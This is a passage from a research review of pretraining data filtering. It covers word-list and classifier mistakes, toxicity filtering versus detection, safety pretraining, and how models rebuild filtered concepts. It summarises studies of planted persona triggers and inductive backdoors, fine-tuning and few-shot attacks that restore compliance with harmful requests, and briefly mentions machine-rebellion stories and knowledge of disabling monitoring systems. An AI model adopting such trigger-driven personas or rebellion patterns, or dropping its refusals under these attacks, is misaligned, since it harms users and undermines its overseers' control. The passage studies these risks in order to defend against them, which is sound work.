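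Lowering the share of examples that carry a pattern can even strengthen the pattern. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets a name that has been out of use since the 19th century. The model then took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its replies to Michael. After the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users get modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%, because the contrast let the model connect the old-fashioned style with Michael's name. A filter might have a similar effect if the documents it missed shared a feature that the rest of the corpus lacked. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models with an artificial trigger, so it is unclear whether this would happen in pretraining.

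Competition between texts may explain much of this evidence. A made-up trigger occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so nothing contradicts the planted documents, and a few hundred are enough to teach the model the trigger. A story about a machine, however, begins like many others, and a model trained to predict text learns how often each continuation follows. Its default behaviour would then depend on each continuation's share of the texts on the same subject.

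It therefore matters a lot which documents the filter removes by mistake, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. Suppose the corpus in the table also has a million documents about machines that behave well. Before filtering, 91% of its machine stories end in rebellion. If the filter's 900,000 mistakes are spread evenly over all harmless text, 990,000 of the friendly documents survive beside 500,000 rebellious ones, and the rebellious share drops to 34%. If the mistakes all fall on documents about friendly machines, which resemble the target more than a recipe does, only 100,000 of them survive and the rebellious share is still 83%.

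### Which writers and subjects a filter removes by mistake

Real filters do make mistakes in clusters. C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from a 2019 web crawl, is the best-documented early case. They dropped every page containing any word on a list of obscenities and slurs, originally written to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. According to Dodge and colleagues, this removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

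Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into clusters by vocabulary. Clusters of mostly sexual material held only 31% of the pages, and others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. They also estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a hand-checked sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

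A trained classifier can repeat these mistakes without any word list. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and the names of minority groups are overrepresented in toxic comments because so much real abuse is aimed at them. A classifier then treats the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned or steered a finished model, GPT-2, away from toxicity. One steering method made the model 2.1 times worse at predicting harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 times worse at predicting harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, as measured by perplexity, a standard score for prediction error.

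Welbl and colleagues found the same kind of damage after filtering a pretraining corpus. They scored C4 with Perspective API, removed pages above a chosen toxicity score and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the rest. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but after filtering, predictions were worse for text about the women. The loss rose more for African American English than for White-aligned English, and among the ethnic groups tested, it rose most for text about Hispanic Americans. The classifier's bias also distorted the evaluation. When Perspective API scored text from the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% of the texts it rated as toxic contained the word "gay".

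These studies are five years old, but developers still use the same kinds of filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight ways to keep out harmful text, from word lists and blocked websites to human review. They ran seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English pages each, from a 2024 web crawl. They counted how many mentions of named men and women each filter removed, using a database of 10.8 million people. They use "post-colonial" to describe people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

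| Mentions removed (%) | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
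| Similarity to well-rated web pages | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Each of the five harm filters affected a group of women most, and gender generally made more difference than origin. A developer would probably want some of these removals. Among Western women, the occupation that harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which isn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. The study counts mentions and doesn't train any models, so it can't show how much a loss of one or two per cent would matter.

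It also shows how little the filters overlap in what they flag. The FastText and profanity-check classifiers are both meant to catch toxic language, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. The filters in the last two rows of the table select for quality and are poor substitutes for a harm filter. The Wikipedia-based one removed 15% of all sentences but kept about 90% of those the harm filters flagged.

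### Having less text and losing particular text

A filter costs a model something in two ways: the corpus gets smaller, and certain kinds of text become rare or disappear. The cost of a smaller corpus is easy to estimate from a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. The standard one, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 along with their Chinchilla model, gives the loss as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{M^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

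where $M$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Only the last term depends on the amount of data. If a filter removes 10% of the tokens, that term grows by a factor of $0.9^{-\beta}$. The original fit put $\beta$ at about 0.28 and a later reanalysis at about 0.37, so the increase is

$$0.9^{-0.28} \approx 1.030 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 0.9^{-0.37} \approx 1.040$$

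or 3 to 4% of one part of the loss. The total rises by a smaller percentage. The estimate assumes that the removed tokens are a random sample of the corpus and that the developer has no spare text to replace them.

A filter removes some kinds of text more than others, so the damage to the model can be concentrated in those kinds. In Welbl and colleagues' experiments, the mildest filter removed 15% of the documents, while the number of training steps stayed the same. The model's loss rose from 2.30 to 2.33 on the least toxic test pages and from 2.62 to 3.16 on the most toxic ones, an increase 18 times as large. An average over all text would hide most of this difference, and it would also hide damage to a dialect that makes up 0.07% of the corpus. Readers therefore learn little about what a model has lost when a developer reports that filtering left general performance unchanged.

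Even a small general loss might be worth avoiding if the removed text has some value. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether developers with enough computing power should filter for quality at all. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the public web archive used in most large corpora, and made five filtered versions of the sample. The mildest filter, which required a few common English words, kept 50.4% of the tokens, and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version for many passes and compared the lowest loss they could reach on three cleaner collections of text.

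The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters and showed no sign of catching up without them. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on unfiltered text did better than those trained with any of the five filters, provided training went on long enough. The researchers then deliberately added junk documents. Documents of random letters did little harm to the larger models. Documents with shuffled words eventually helped, even when there was several times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. Shuffled text still keeps related words near each other, such as "France" and "Paris" in a sentence about the capital of France.

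With more data, unfiltered text needed more training to outperform filtered text. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to beat one trained on text filtered with RefinedWeb, a standard set of quality filters, but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. Extrapolating to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would give better results at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. They expect quality filters to remain useful until training reaches that scale. They tested only one type of network and no post-training, and their web pages all date from before 2023, when there was less machine-written text.

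The result is weaker evidence against removing harmful text than the paper's title might suggest. The filters discarded between half and almost all of the corpus, far more than the roughly 8% that Deep Ignorance's stricter filter removed. They selected for quality, which Stranisci and Hardmeier found has little to do with harm. The researchers measured how well a model predicts clean text, not how it behaves when a prompt casts it as a machine facing shutdown.

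More useful for a diffuse pattern is their account of when filtering does help. Large models cope well with irrelevant text but not with text that gives the wrong continuation, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen". In simplified form, let $p$ be the share of training texts similar to the prompt that continue in the desired way. The filter keeps a fraction $k_d$ of these and a fraction $k_u$ of the texts that continue in an undesired way. Afterwards the desired share is

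$$p' = \frac{p\,k_d}{p\,k_d + (1-p)\,k_u}$$

Filtering helps only if $k_u$ is smaller than $k_d$, and it can't help much if $p$ is already close to 1. For textbook facts, $p$ seems to be high. In the subjects that Mohri and colleagues checked, web pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. If most stories about machines include a rebellion, $p$ is low for that pattern and a filter could help a great deal, but only if it can tell a friendly robot from a murderous one. In the earlier example with a million friendly documents, $p$ is 9% before filtering. Filtering raises it to 66% if the filter's mistakes are spread evenly, but only to 17% if they all fall on stories about friendly machines.

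### Filters and censorship

A filter good enough to remove a narrative could also remove a political opinion. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that researchers who improve such methods are also improving them for governments and companies that want to control information. Word lists can already remove a particular event from a corpus, and classifiers can remove a viewpoint. Better language models make these classifiers easier to build. As evidence, they cite press reports that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and collect keywords that violate "core socialist values". Official censorship has also shaped so much of the available text in simplified Chinese that Western models have given censored answers when prompted in that script.

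Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, and they discuss the objection that they exaggerate the danger. A government set on censorship can ban a model instead, and courts in liberal democracies offer some protection. But the strongest objection comes from their own comparison of methods. Censoring a model by filtering its corpus requires control of the whole training process and the money to train a new model. A hidden instruction placed before every conversation costs almost nothing and works at once. When Elon Musk wanted his company's model Grok to reflect his politics, the changes apparently came from such instructions. Better pretraining filters would therefore add little to what a censor can already do.

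That reply is more persuasive about cost than about secrecy. Users can see a refusal and may find a way around it, but a model that never read an opinion doesn't need to refuse to express it. A censor can also tolerate more mistakes than a safety team. A censor who doesn't mind losing a million harmless documents can set the filter's threshold low enough to catch nearly everything, so the difficulty of labelling a viewpoint precisely offers only limited protection. Ball and Hackemann want developers to show their data and methods at least to independent auditors. But Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent technical reports describe their filters more vaguely than older ones did, and they found no mention of harm filtering for ten of the models they surveyed, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

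## Toxicity filtering and the loss of recognition

Developers have filtered for toxicity longer than for any other diffuse pattern, and the filters make models less toxic, despite their many mistakes. But a model also needs to recognise toxicity, whether to moderate a forum or to tell when a user is asking it to write abuse. Filtering seems to weaken this ability, and it may also make the finished assistant harder to keep safe.

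### Less toxic output, poorer detection

The trade-off is clearest in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), for which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one thing about the corpus at a time. In the toxicity experiments, they used Perspective API to score the pages of C4 from 0 to 1 and removed those above a threshold. For one model, they used an "inverse" filter that removed the least toxic pages instead.

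They then gave the models prompts designed to draw out abuse and counted how many continuations Perspective API rated as toxic. To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive text and had it classify new ones. They tested general ability with about 30 sets of questions on other subjects. The table gives the percentage change from a model trained on unfiltered C4.

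| Removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Pages scoring above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Pages scoring above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Pages scoring above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Pages scoring above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and reduced toxicity detection by 5% on average, but the loss was much larger on difficult cases. Accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 90.2% on Toxigen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, but from 84.2% to 75.6% on the hardest test set, which consists of examples designed to fool classifiers. All the models were trained on labelled examples just before the test, but this didn't make up for what the filter had removed.

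Perspective API was used both to select the pages to remove and to score the output, so some of the fall in toxicity may just mean that the model produced less of whatever that classifier scores as toxic. The detection results don't have this problem, because their labels came from other sources.

Filtering for quality had nearly the opposite effects. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books. Removing the lowest-scoring 27% of C4 improved question answering and toxicity detection by 1.2% each, but increased toxic output by 11.1%. In the Pile, another large corpus they studied, books ranked near the top for quality but also contained the most profanity and sexual material.

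Longpre and colleagues advise developers to protect a model's ability to detect toxicity when pretraining it, and to use other methods to curb its toxic output later.

### Adding toxic text to make a model easier to control

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes this advice further. The researchers added toxic text to a clean corpus, expecting that a model with a clearer concept of toxicity would be easier to steer away from it.

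Their reasoning starts from the way networks store concepts. A model seems to represent many of its features as directions in the space of its activations. It has more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a feature $i$ by its largest overlap with any other feature:

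$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the unit vector in the direction of feature $i$. Entanglement is 0 when that direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 when it is the same as another direction or its exact opposite. Pushing the activations along an entangled direction also changes other features, so steering a model away from toxicity could damage unrelated abilities.

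They first tried this on a toy network with a four-dimensional internal space. Its training data came from three simple random processes, each of which could produce four different sequences, making twelve features in all. With $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, the most entangled feature can't score below

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{(n-1)\,d}} = \sqrt{\frac{12-4}{11 \times 4}} \approx 0.43$$

In practice the typical score was about 0.8. The researchers then made one of the three processes rarer than the others and trained the network ten times on each mixture. Features from the rare process were more entangled than the rest, but the difference nearly disappeared as that process's share of the data grew. If toxicity behaves the same way, a filter that makes it rare will leave it entangled with other concepts.

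For a more realistic test, the team trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text at about 20 billion tokens and varied how many posts they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that these posts made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the mixture. They trained two models on each mixture. General ability barely changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% without 4chan data and 32.1% with 10% 4chan data.

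To find out how clearly the models represented toxicity, the team trained linear probes to tell toxic from harmless statements in the Toxigen dataset. They trained one probe on each of the network's 384 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Adding 25% 4chan text to the training data raised the probes' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it produced more heads with unusually high accuracy. These heads matter most for steering, which changes only the 30 most accurate.

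The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text, at three steering strengths. Perspective API rated the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100. The prompts were Toxigen statements and Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic text. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, so a higher loss means steering has damaged the model more.

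| Steering | Clean: Toxigen | Clean: Real Toxicity | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: Toxigen | 10% 4chan: Real Toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model, as expected. With weak steering, its Toxigen score drops to 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model with medium steering still scores 28.31 at a higher loss of 2.72. Comparing the models at the same steering strength would be misleading, because strong steering, for example, raises the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model but by only 0.28 in the clean one.

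At similar losses, the 4chan model is much less toxic on Toxigen throughout. Its advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts disappears with stronger steering, where it scores 14.28 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scores 13.33 at 2.88. The researchers trained their probes on Toxigen statements, which may explain part of the difference between the two tests.

When toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, the toxicity of the steered models rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment, since 10% may only suit models and corpora as small as theirs.

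The benefit also appeared with direct preference optimization (DPO), a post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.86 on Toxigen and the 10% model 27.45, at almost the same loss. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the gap was much smaller, 39.27 against 37.62. When attacked with automatically generated prompts designed to break safeguards, the strongly steered 4chan model gave harmful answers 38.5% of the time and the clean one 46%.

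These results favour adding some toxic text to the training data if the developer controls the finished model. They are less encouraging for a model that anyone can download, because a user who switches off the steering gets a more toxic model than one trained only on clean data. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from toxicity itself. Posts on 4chan differ from C4 pages in slang, informality and subject matter as well as abuse, and the team didn't train a model on harmless forum posts for comparison. Toxicity spread thinly through normal web pages might not give a model as distinct a concept of it.

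### Models trained only on safe text

In *Safety Pretraining* by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), a model trained only on the safest text became more likely to answer harmful requests. The researchers used two classifiers to score web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and took the higher score for each page. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several versions of a corpus, starting with only the pages that scored 0 and adding new material in stages.

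A language model first rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding an explanation of the harm. One original was a bare web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewrite is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was and why people did it. The model used twelve formats in all, including podcasts and classroom lectures.

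Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and explains why. The researchers also had these dialogues turned into articles, which they call moral education, about the ethics of the same situations.

Each model then had the same post-training, which included practice in refusing, and afterwards almost never complied with harmful requests. To test how well the refusals would last, the team fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no harmful content. Such fine-tuning is known to weaken refusal unintentionally. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning, and their reported average scores on nine tests of general ability.

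| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% supports this, as does the fall to 33.6% after they added the rewritten pages. The last two rows are weaker support, because refusals and moral lessons directly train the behaviour that the test measures. These rows show that good examples help, but a model might learn just as much from those examples without any other contact with harmful material.

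Another addition used the model's ability to recognise harm. The team inserted a special marker at random places in harmful pages, at up to 5% of positions, so that the model learned to predict it near such text. A model trained on perfectly filtered text could not learn this association. When the model later writes an answer, a program compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half that the model rates most likely to be followed by the marker. With this method, compliance after the mathematics training fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the marker was added only in post-training.

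*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that models trained on a rewritten corpus were much less toxic and did about as well on other tasks, but that the rewriting sometimes lost sarcasm, emotional intensity and other features of tone. A model trained on such text could have trouble with insults that depend on tone.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They used only safe text for the first 0, 20 or 60% of training, then added the rewritten pages, refusals and other material. They trained another model on only safe text throughout. With ordinary text generation, this model was the least safe of the base models, and those that switched after 20 or 60% were the safest. With the program that checks for the marker, adding the new material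 from the start worked best.

Probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in models trained on the new material earlier. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that exposure sharpens the concept, though here the exposure was mostly to explanations and refusals. The safe-only model was trained on neither these nor harmful text, so we can't tell which omission explains its poor result.

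The two papers' results suggest different effects of filtering on factual knowledge. In the later paper, the safe-only model answered 6.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the new material from the beginning. In the earlier paper, the safe-only model scored slightly higher than the model with all the additions, 34.6% against 33.3%.

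### Is ignorance of toxicity to blame?

Some of these losses could occur because the filtered model has less text to learn from, not because it lacks toxic examples in particular. Longpre and colleagues raise this possibility for their question-answering results. A proper test would compare the filtered model with one trained after removing an equal amount of harmless text instead.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) removed toxic sentences from the training data of very small models, which were trained on about 100 million words. This made the models less biased and somewhat worse at language tasks. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance equally but reduced bias less. In these models, the loss of performance came from having less text, while the fall in bias depended on which text was removed. Losing text matters more with such a small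 corpus, and a developer with trillions of tokens could replace what the filter removed.

A smaller corpus can't easily explain the loss of toxicity detection. Longpre and colleagues' quality filter removed 27% of the data and improved detection, whereas a toxicity filter that removed 24% made it worse. The source of the text seems to matter more than the amount. When they removed books from the Pile, about 7% of the data, detection fell by 1.3% and question answering by 2.7%. Removing code and mathematics, 19% of the data, had almost no effect on either. Books contain a lot of abusive language but also many other kinds, so this comparison doesn't show whether detection fell because the model saw less toxic text or less varied text.

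There is also evidence that a model can avoid toxic output without a clear concept of toxicity. For *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each training example influenced toxic output. They trained a small model on a billion tokens, removed the most influential examples, and trained it again. Removing up to 10% of the examples lowered toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but also made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Either the remaining examples still contained enough toxicity for the model to learn it, or the influence scores missed the right examples.

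The researchers suspected both problems. They changed the method to score single tokens, and subtracted each token's influence on harmless output so that common words wouldn't rank highly. Instead of deleting the worst tokens, about 2% of the total, they penalised the model for predicting them:

$$L = -\sum_{t \notin T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{t \in T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

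Here $T$ is the set of toxic tokens in a document, $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the usual loss on the non-toxic tokens. The second grows when the model gives toxic tokens a high probability, so training pushes that probability down.

This made models up to ten times less toxic with little effect on fluency. It also made it harder to elicit toxic text with adversarial prompts. The team looked for a direction in the activations that represented toxicity and found none in any layer.

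This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that models became easier to control as their concept of toxicity grew clearer, because the two methods work differently. Steering needs an internal direction to push against, while the penalty teaches the model not to produce toxic text in the first place. Coalson and colleagues' models were trained on all the toxic text and learned to give it a low probability, which suggests that a model can learn from toxic text without learning to write it. The result doesn't show that such a model could moderate a forum, and the lack of an internal direction for toxicity is a reason to doubt it.

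All the models in these experiments were small by current standards, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Filtering might harm larger models less, because they have more dimensions in which to keep concepts apart and even a good filter would leave them many more toxic examples. But they also learn more concepts that must share those dimensions, so it is hard to predict from the toy network how entangled toxicity would be in a much larger model.

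### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering worked well for weapons-related biology, where the filtered models resisted long retraining, but it did surprisingly little to make models refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and models can learn it only from a small part of the corpus, whereas toxicity and compliance with harmful requests are propensities that need no precise knowledge. For example, a model that writes fluent English already has the words for an insult, but it needs more than fluency to identify which mutation makes a virus more infectious.

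On this view, Maini and Li's teams are right that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to resist it, but this applies only to propensities. A model doesn't need to know how to build a weapon to refuse to give instructions for building one.

O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on raw data and the other on filtered data, both with post-training. They tried several ways of getting the models to comply with harmful requests, then measured compliance on 250 new requests. When they fine-tuned both models for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. When they instead put examples of an assistant complying into the prompt, with no further training, the filtered model was much more vulnerable.

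Circuit breaking protected both models well. The team also trained the models on incompetent answers to harmful requests, hoping they would comply without being useful, but this mostly failed.

The fine-tuning results agree only partly with those of Maini and colleagues. In their test, a model trained only on safe data was less safe than an unfiltered one after harmless training in mathematics. In this study, the filtered model was slightly safer than the unfiltered one after training on harmful answers. Both results suggest that filtering gives little lasting protection, but not that it always makes a model less safe.

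Filtering does affect a model's default propensities. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter halved toxic output, which is a large change. But the filter doesn't seem to help the model resist a prompt or a little retraining that pushes it toward toxic output.

If this explanation is right, filtering out stories about rebellious machines could make a base model less likely to continue a neutral scene with a revolt. But a few examples in the prompt would bring the behaviour back, and the filtered model might be worse at noticing when someone had cast it as the villain. Filtering out the technical details of disabling a monitoring system should have a more lasting effect, because the model couldn't work them out from the plot of a film.

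O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation, and some of the evidence fits another explanation equally well. Rathi and Radford successfully filtered out medicine even though it is not confined to a small subset of documents, so precision may matter more than rarity. Their filtered model readily refuses medical questions, which could be because medicine is knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues would expect, or because it has a distinctive vocabulary.

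Crude slurs could help decide between these explanations, because using them is a propensity but they are as easy to find as medical terms. If vocabulary is what matters, filtering out slurs should give lasting protection, but if the distinction between knowledge and propensities matters, that protection should fail under a short prompt or light retraining. The existing comparison can't settle this, because the biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and no chat training, while the models tested for compliance had 1.7 billion and had learned to refuse. The filters also differed. A fair test would use the same model, post-training and attacks for both kinds of target, with filters that catch an equal share of each.

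## How a model can rebuild a concept from what remains

Even a filter that removed every statement of a pattern might not keep a model from learning it. Training reinforces whatever helps the model predict the next word, including patterns that no document states. If knowing an unstated fact makes many pages slightly easier to predict, training will push the model towards that fact.

The reason lies in how evidence adds up. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_0$ are two rival accounts of the world, and the documents $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are independent of one another under either account. Then

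$$\log\frac{P(z_1\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(z_0\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}=\log\frac{P(z_1)}{P(z_0)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(d_i\mid z_1)}{P(d_i\mid z_0)}$$

A page that states the answer gives a model strong evidence, and a filter can find that page. A page that only hints at the answer gives weak evidence, but there may be thousands of such pages, and their evidence adds up. For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time, with both equally likely at the start. A single head favours the 80% coin by only 8 to 7, but after 80 heads and 20 tails the odds are about 13 to 1 in its favour, even though no single toss would seem worth removing. Language models don't do this calculation exactly, so only experiments can show how much of a concept they rebuild.

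### Facts that outlive their sentences

Single facts are the easiest case to test because a researcher can list the sentences that state them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) deleted the likely sources of facts and retrained the model. They needed facts with known sources to check methods that estimate which training examples a model's answer depends on.

The researchers first trained a model with 356 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tested it on facts that link two names, such as a country and its capital. For each fact, the model ranked an average of about 32 candidate answers in three differently worded sentences. It counted as knowing the fact only if it ranked the right answer first in all three. They considered only the 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences, and the model knew 659 of these.

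For each known fact, they deleted every sentence that contained both names, including aliases and words such as "Italian" for Italy. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names, unless that name occurred in 30,000 or more sentences, because deleting every mention of a name as common as France would have changed the whole corpus. This removed 2.3 million sentences, or 1.2% of the total.

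A new model trained on the remaining data still got 398 of the 659 facts right. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. In a similar pair of models trained on openly licensed text, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1%.

Some of these correct answers may not reflect knowledge of the facts. The filtered Wikipedia model also got 158 facts right that the original had got wrong, which the researchers attribute to weaker competition among the answers. For instance, with "Warsaw" deleted, the model can pick "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. The same effect could have helped it get some of the 398 facts right, and the filter will have missed some aliases. Still, when the researchers ranked the sentences that most influenced each answer in the original model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Much of what looks like knowledge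 of a fact may come from knowing roughly which names go with which kind of question.

Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the single-name sentences because of an earlier result in *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025). That team took early versions of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and reran a short stretch of pretraining with some documents replaced. They tested the facts each model had originally learned during that stretch. Replacing the documents that mentioned both names lowered accuracy, but left it 30.7 to 66.5 points above the score for always giving the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either name. Those documents made up 17 to 44% of the text.

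The models had trained on unfiltered text before that stretch, so they may already have partly learned the facts. Nadkarni and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that chains of documents may link the two names through a third. They also tested exam questions. No pair of names identifies the relevant pages for these, so they replaced the documents that a keyword search ranked highest. In the smaller model, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3% on a set of science questions, but only from 89.8% to 76.0% on the broader MMLU exam. The larger model lost more on MMLU (38.0 points) than on the science questions (30.0 points). Both models still scored well above the roughly 25% that giving the most common answer would earn on either test, so the documents that the search found can't account for everything they had learned.

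Models can even learn a fact better from indirect text than from a plain statement of it. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts. From plain statements, the models mostly learned that the two names in a fact appear together, so they favoured the same answer even when the sentence contained a "not". They learned the factual association more easily from texts that identified the answer only through some other attribute, such as a colour. A filter that deletes plain statements would leave these indirect texts in place.

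Filtering has had more mixed results with grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence containing words such as "himself" and "herself" from a corpus of 5.6 billion tokens. Accuracy at choosing between "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" then fell from 75.0% to 49.9%, which is no better than chance. Grammar pervades a language more than a fact such as the capital of Poland does, but deletion worked here because the pattern depends on a handful of words that a filter can find. In a study that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases built like "a beautiful five days". Their models still learned to accept such phrases from related constructions that remained in the text. Filtering out a story or a stereotype would probably have a result much closer to this one.

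### Piecing together what no document states

A model can sometimes also name what scattered evidence points to. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements about five cities, each identified only by a number. Every statement gave the distance or direction from one of these cities to a familiar city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement came close to identifying a city. When asked which city a number stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about the city's country and food.

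In another task, the researchers trained models on the results of coin tosses, one at a time. Models trained on an 80% coin gave more probability to the 80% answer than models trained on a 70% coin did. The researchers used this difference to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly. Telling the coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the models must have combined information from many examples.

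Putting up to 200 of the same examples in a prompt worked much less well. The inference therefore seems to happen during training, where nobody can read it, rather than when the model answers. The inference was also unreliable. When the training examples gave the model no name to attach to the hidden pattern, it did better than the baseline but poorly overall. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now very old.

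In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a similar result for a persona in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned a model on biographical details that were each harmless but together matched one notorious historical figure. The model took on that figure's persona, even in conversations unrelated to those details. A filter that checks documents one at a time would have no basis for removing any of them.

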